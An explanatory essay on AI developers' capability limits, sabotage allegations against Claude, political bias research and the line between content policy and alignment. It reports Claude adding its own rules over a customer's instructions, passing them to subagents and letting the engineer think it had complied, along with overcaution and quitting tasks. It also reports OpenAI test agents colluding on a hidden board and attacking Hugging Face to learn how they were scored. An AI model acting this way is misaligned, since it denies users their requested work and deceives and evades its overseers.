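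Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. In his view, this would let the frontier advance and widen the gap in power. His objection applies Guillaume Verdon's worry about concentrated capability to a specific policy. Anthropic could answer that slowing its competitors still slows the field overall, but that answer works only if Anthropic is also more careful than they are. Customers have to take that on trust, which is harder when the company has just planned to mislead some of them. The revised card doesn't make it easier, since one of its headings calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

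Hidden limits also undermine outside evaluation. If independent researchers had tested Fable 5 on building AI systems and got poor results, they couldn't have known whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had limited it. People worried about AI risk rely on such tests to check what companies report about their models' dangerous abilities.

Anthropic backed down almost immediately, telling reporters by June 10 that it would make the limits visible. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. The company rewrote that part of the system card on June 11. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped restrictions on AI research entirely.

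Anthropic did plan to give some customers deliberately worse work without telling them, and it did so for about two days. But the policy covered a very small share of use, and Anthropic had disclosed it, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. The episode does not support the charge that Anthropic sabotaged users in general, or the idea that hidden limits explain the ordinary complaints of people who used Claude for essays or spreadsheets.

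### Limits trained into version 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. This time Anthropic had held back the model's progress during training in the research skills most likely to speed up AI development, according to the announcement, which Breunig (2026) quotes at length in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. In areas such as improving language model architecture or optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, version 5.2 performed at about the level of the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

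This is a better example of a developer lowering ability than anything in the June dispute. The reduction is also deliberate, whereas the alignment tax is a side effect that developers try to avoid. Because the limit is in the weights, switching off a classifier can't lift it, and vetted users of Mythos 5.2 had the same limit as everyone else. But Anthropic described holding back an improvement rather than removing a skill that earlier models had. A critic can fairly say that version 5.2 is less capable at AI research than it could have been.

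It is harder to know whether the limit affected only the skills it was meant to. Anthropic said it had made sure the training changes did not affect coding by AI agents, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. It also said it did not weaken these abilities while the model was serving users, and that requests on a small set of topics would visibly go to Opus 5. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scored below GLM-5.3, a competing model. That result is consistent with the limit Anthropic announced, but it can't show whether related skills suffered too. Finding out would require comparing the model with a version trained without the limit.

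### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

About two weeks later, users began to accuse Claude of ruining their work on purpose. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the accusations to a post on X on November 24, with more following on November 27. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), startup founder Pietro Schirano alleged that Claude models used for AI research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" to send such work to competing models. He also said that when he confronted Claude, it admitted to a mistake but didn't explain it.

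A developer known as Astropulse compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000, and then had Gemini audit his other projects. Gemini reported that Claude had made active decisions to slow down his tools. The comparison could show that Claude did the job badly, but not why, because two systems that make different choices about a training run can get very different results without any ill intent. Gemini's audit is also weak evidence of intent, since it had only the finished code to examine.

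Drew Breunig, founder of the software company Cmpnd, makes a similar point about confessions, saying that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user at the end of a long, disappointing session, even if it made a good choice. He suggests testing this by confronting a model angrily after it has done something well. Asking a model why it did something can turn up a useful clue, such as an old instruction it was still following, but its explanation needs checking against the record of what it did. As of November 27, he had not seen anyone publish full records or a repeatable experiment.

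Breunig also has an innocent explanation for much of the behaviour. Developers train current models to work through long tasks without asking many questions, so the models make many decisions that the user never sees. In his own experiments, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and change several variables before the next run without telling him. That can ruin an experiment, because nobody can tell which change caused the result. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. He had seen similar problems with GPT and GLM models, and even with models that had their safety guardrails removed. If he is right, behaviour that looks like sabotage can occur without safety training.

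Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X the night before November 28. He denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and said that mistakes which other AI agents catch are not sabotage. He acknowledged the hidden limits from June, which the company had since removed, and attributed some of the recent reports to what *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) calls "overcaution". According to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, he meant that during long tasks Claude held too firmly to rules it had made up for itself. He added that the problem was not specific to machine-learning research.

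His denial is plausible, though it comes from an interested party. Anthropic had told users about the trained limit in the 5.2 announcement, so a secret scheme on top of it would have been a much greater deception than the one in June, which the company had disclosed itself. There was no public evidence of such a scheme. But overcaution is still a fault in the model, and a user who loses a week's work to it has reason to complain. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports another possible source of suspicion, a finding in the 5.2 system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. It is unclear from that figure why the model quit, but a user who met the same behaviour could easily have taken it for obstruction.

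Jake Kozloski, chief executive of Keeper, a dating company that uses AI to match people, complained that Claude had quietly added rules to make the company's attraction model ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour. He also accused Claude of deliberately breaking a model that estimated people's intelligence. He published extracts from the company's logs, in which Claude appeared to interfere with an engineer's attempt to let users choose matches by race and skin colour. In his view, the logs showed Claude inventing its own moral rules and passing them on through the other AI agents it was directing.

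This case is better documented than most of the accusations because Keeper released logs, though it chose which parts to release. Many people would think Claude had good reason to object to the feature, and one Bluesky user mocked Kozloski for complaining publicly. But if Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude changed a customer's product and let the engineer believe it had followed instructions, which is a failure of intent alignment even if the feature was objectionable. If Claude had openly refused, the engineer could have argued with it, written the code himself or used another model.

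## Political bias, content rules and alignment

A political slant is harder to notice than a refusal, because the model still answers and the answer may read as plain fact. In most tests since 2023, chatbots have leaned left. These tests are weaker evidence about the cause, which could be the text a base model learns from, the examples it is later trained to imitate, the opinions of the people who rate its answers, or safety training itself.

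### The early measurements

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that a model gave each option and compared this spread with the answers of 60 groups of people, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their score for the match between a model $m$ and a group $G$ is

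$$A(m,G)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_m(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

Here $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the two distributions of answers to question $q$, $N_q$ is the number of options, and $W$ is the smallest amount of probability movement, measured in steps along the answer scale, needed to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI's base model davinci matched the opinions of very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774) about equally. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, the scores fell to 0.661 for the very conservative and 0.721 for liberals, a drop about twice as large for the very conservative. Part of the reason is probably that the tuned model's answers varied too little. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which exaggerates the views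 of Democrats.

The views of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, wealthy people. That roughly fits OpenAI's description of the raters for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had degrees. It gives some support to the concern behind Marc Andreessen's question about whose values a model learns. But OpenAI hadn't published who rated answers for its commercial models, and AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models. Comparing tuned models with base models also captures the effects of all post-training, so it can't show what safety training alone did.

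For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones, both left of centre. Five base models scored near the centre, but 42% of their responses were invalid, and their scores were hard to tell from random guessing. Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive on whether post-training adds the political lean.

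Rozado also trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 on only about 7 million tokens each, so a developer who wanted to impose a political view could do it cheaply. He warned against concluding that companies had done so, since a political lean could result accidentally from annotator instructions or prevailing cultural norms.

Rozado's next study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), relied less on quizzes. He also compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. Chatbots again leaned left, and on these three measures base models did too, but more mildly. xAI's Grok was among the least slanted chatbots but still leaned left, even though Elon Musk had founded the company partly in protest at "woke" AI.

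### Text, examples or raters

To find the cause, researchers need to see the training data, which is possible only with open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the data behind three open models and had other language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining data contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the examples that OLMo 3 later learned to imitate, the ratio was about 6.3 to 1, although only 2.6% of those examples were political.

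Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as the finished version on each broad policy issue, though less firmly. This makes it hard to blame the whole lean on raters or safety rules, because a base model has had neither. Across eight issues, the stances in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. That is high, but it rests on eight points per model and can't show that the data caused the stances.

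Of the studies here, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues' *Value Drifts* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training. They took Llama and Qwen base models through post-training one stage at a time, asked them 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Most of the change came early in the stage where models learn to imitate example responses, and its direction depended on the examples. Training a small Llama model on real conversations with GPT-3.5 raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. When the model was trained on a set of synthetic task instructions instead, that probability barely changed, and the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

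Preference training afterwards changed little, even with Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The preferred and rejected answers in such data differ mostly in style and length, so training on them has little effect on a model's stance on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. The standard RLHF algorithm hardly changed it even with those pairs, because its penalty on drift kept the model near its starting point.

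So post-training does shift models' political views, but the harmlessness comparisons seem to contribute little to that shift. Safety training could still have an indirect effect, because GPT-3.5 had learned to be cautious on contested subjects, and a model trained to imitate its conversations learns that caution too. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant link between OLMo's leanings on US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. This is weak evidence, since the preference data had relevant documents for only 10 of the 32 cases.

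### What newer models do

Most models still lean left in recent tests. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models role-played 20 political scenarios and were scored from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by the company Promptfoo in which every leading model scored left of centre on 2,500 political statements, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

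Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that both Republican and Democratic users saw a left-leaning bias in chatbots' answers on contentious topics (Harrison, 2025). Prompting many of the models to be more neutral made users trust them more. The slant also goes beyond American party politics. In *Import AI 422*, Clark describes a Meta study that compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. People's values varied a great deal, but every model favoured secular answers that stressed self-expression.

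The companies' own tests report better results, partly because they measure something else. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier ones, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real answers were biased. When bias appeared, MediaPost reports, the model usually gave a political opinion as its own, covered only one side, or amplified the user's slant. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that OpenAI's claims about objectivity didn't match what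 it was testing. A chatbot that stops validating users' political views may still get contested facts wrong.

To test for political bias, Anthropic asks a model for help with both sides of an issue. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model is asked to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens it. An automated grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic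 tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic conceded there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

A model can score high here and still score as left-leaning on a quiz, just as a debating coach can prepare both teams equally well and still have political views. A model's description of itself doesn't settle the matter either, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models place themselves in the centre when asked but answer individual questions as left-wing libertarians. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) searched one model for internal features that seemed to represent political content. Five of these features were sometimes active in the base model but inactive on all 84 prompts after post-training, and the paper argues that this training hides partisan structure without removing it. One of the five had also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts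 and car buying, so the features' political labels are only approximate.

These tests of finished products can't separate the effects of safety training from those of anything else. But Anthropic has said that it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it "as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic is therefore imposing a political manner on its model, in this case neutrality.

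### Gemini, Grok and the federal order

The best-known case of a developer imposing its values came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Second World War German uniforms. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

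Critics were right that Google had chosen a social goal and trained its model to pursue it. That goal is reasonable when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog and doesn't say who the person is. But Google hadn't wanted the model to produce images of multiracial Nazis, and it couldn't get the model to apply the goal sensibly.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cited the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and system cards,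 along with a way for users to report bad outputs.

The neutrality principle bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If much of the lean comes from training text, as Ceron and colleagues' results suggest, a company could obey that rule and still produce a left-leaning chatbot. To remove the lean, it would have to do more post-training on political subjects. The order also gave companies a commercial reason to care what the government thinks of their models' politics. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness scores as the administration stepped up its campaign, but the company had begun that work before the order.

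Grok's antisemitic posts, two weeks before the order, are evidence against some critics' expectation that a model with fewer restrictions would be neutral. In its apology, xAI blamed an update that was live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions at the time told it to match the tone of a post and not to fear offending people. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

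xAI added new instructions as well as loosening old ones, so this wasn't a clean experiment. But it shows that when one influence on a model is removed, others still shape its output, such as its training text, its instructions and the user's latest message. Grok later scored near the centre in *PoliticsBench*, but this isn't clear evidence of neutrality. Its results varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models, and an average near zero can come from swinging between the two sides.

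### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from its early days, anticipated this confusion. In December 2022 he defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Whether a chatbot writes sexual material or comments on current politics is a separate decision, which developers could make differently. Solving alignment would let them choose. Christiano cared about alignment mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10–20%.

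He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and present them as alignment's great successes. People annoyed by those systems might then turn against alignment itself. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended his work on RLHF as a basic step that harder research needed, but he also rejected the opposite mistake, "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'" The pseudonymous writer plex later made a similar point about Claude in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, arguing that a friendlier chatbot doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

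Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agreed that a backlash was possible but objected to treating existential safety as separate from present-day uses of AI. He argued that making recommender systems go well would require working out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want, and that far more powerful systems pose the same problem. He also argued that laws against discriminatory AI would create definitions of harm and a bureaucracy that could later delay dangerous releases. He thought safety researchers made more enemies by dismissing people who work on current harms than companies did by making bland chatbots. A commenter replied that the engineers building AI regard many of those people as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so safety researchers would do better to avoid associating with them.

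Neither side had measured what causes a backlash. The "lobotomy" objection closely matches the one Christiano predicted, but this doesn't show that a clearer distinction would have prevented it. Casper's technical point has also held up, since researchers study alignment on commercial chatbots.

### Sorting the cases

Christiano's definition lets us ask, for any episode, whether the developer got what it wanted. Content policies and refusals meant to prevent misuse are deliberate choices, whereas in an alignment failure the system pursues something its developer or operator didn't intend.

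| Case | What the developer wanted | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's biology limits | To keep help from people building weapons | Many harmless questions went to a weaker model | Misuse refusal, too broad |
| Claude's political manner | Answers that favour neither side | Claude scored 95% on Anthropic's own test | Content policy |
| Gemini's soldiers | Varied pictures of people | Variety where history rules it out | Content policy and alignment failure |
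| Grok's posts | A blunter chatbot | Praise for Hitler | Content policy and alignment failure |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents that stayed inside a test | The agents attacked another company | Alignment failure |

The last case shows most plainly why alignment is more than politeness. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

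Changing OpenAI's rules on political or offensive content would not have prevented this. Training the agents to refuse all hacking would not have helped much either, because the test was meant to measure their hacking ability. Critics who want powerful, unfiltered AI have as much reason as anyone to want agents that don't attack outsiders to learn about their own test scores.

### Where the distinction is weakest

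Developers use the same methods, such as RLHF, for all three purposes. Even training aimed at alignment can involve teaching values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misconduct almost to zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

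If teaching a broad moral outlook works better than drilling particular rules, that is good for safety, but it also makes the critics' complaint harder to dismiss. Developers then have a safety reason to give their models a moral outlook written by the company. That outlook needn't be partisan. Honesty and respect for other people's property are not left-wing or right-wing, and Bhatia and colleagues found that harmlessness training could leave a model's stances on abortion and immigration almost unchanged. But someone still has to decide which values count as shared morality and which are political.

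Defining alignment as doing "what the designer wants" also leaves open whose wishes should count. By this definition, the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic planned to secretly weaken for AI researchers would have been perfectly aligned, because it would have done what Anthropic wanted at the user's expense. Guillaume Verdon and Andreessen fear this kind of control, and better alignment could make it worse by giving whoever controls a model a more obedient tool. Christiano advised people with this worry to oppose the harmful uses, or AI development itself, instead of hoping that nobody can control AI. That advice is sensible if customers and voters have some say, but less comforting if a few companies own all the leading models.

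Companies can give users some control over how a model responds. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, though OpenAI still decides which settings exist. The document also describes feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum.

Keeper complained that Claude silently replaced a customer's instruction with its own rule. If this is accurate, a critic of "woke AI" would call it censorship, and an alignment researcher would also object, because the habit is just as dangerous when everybody likes the rule.
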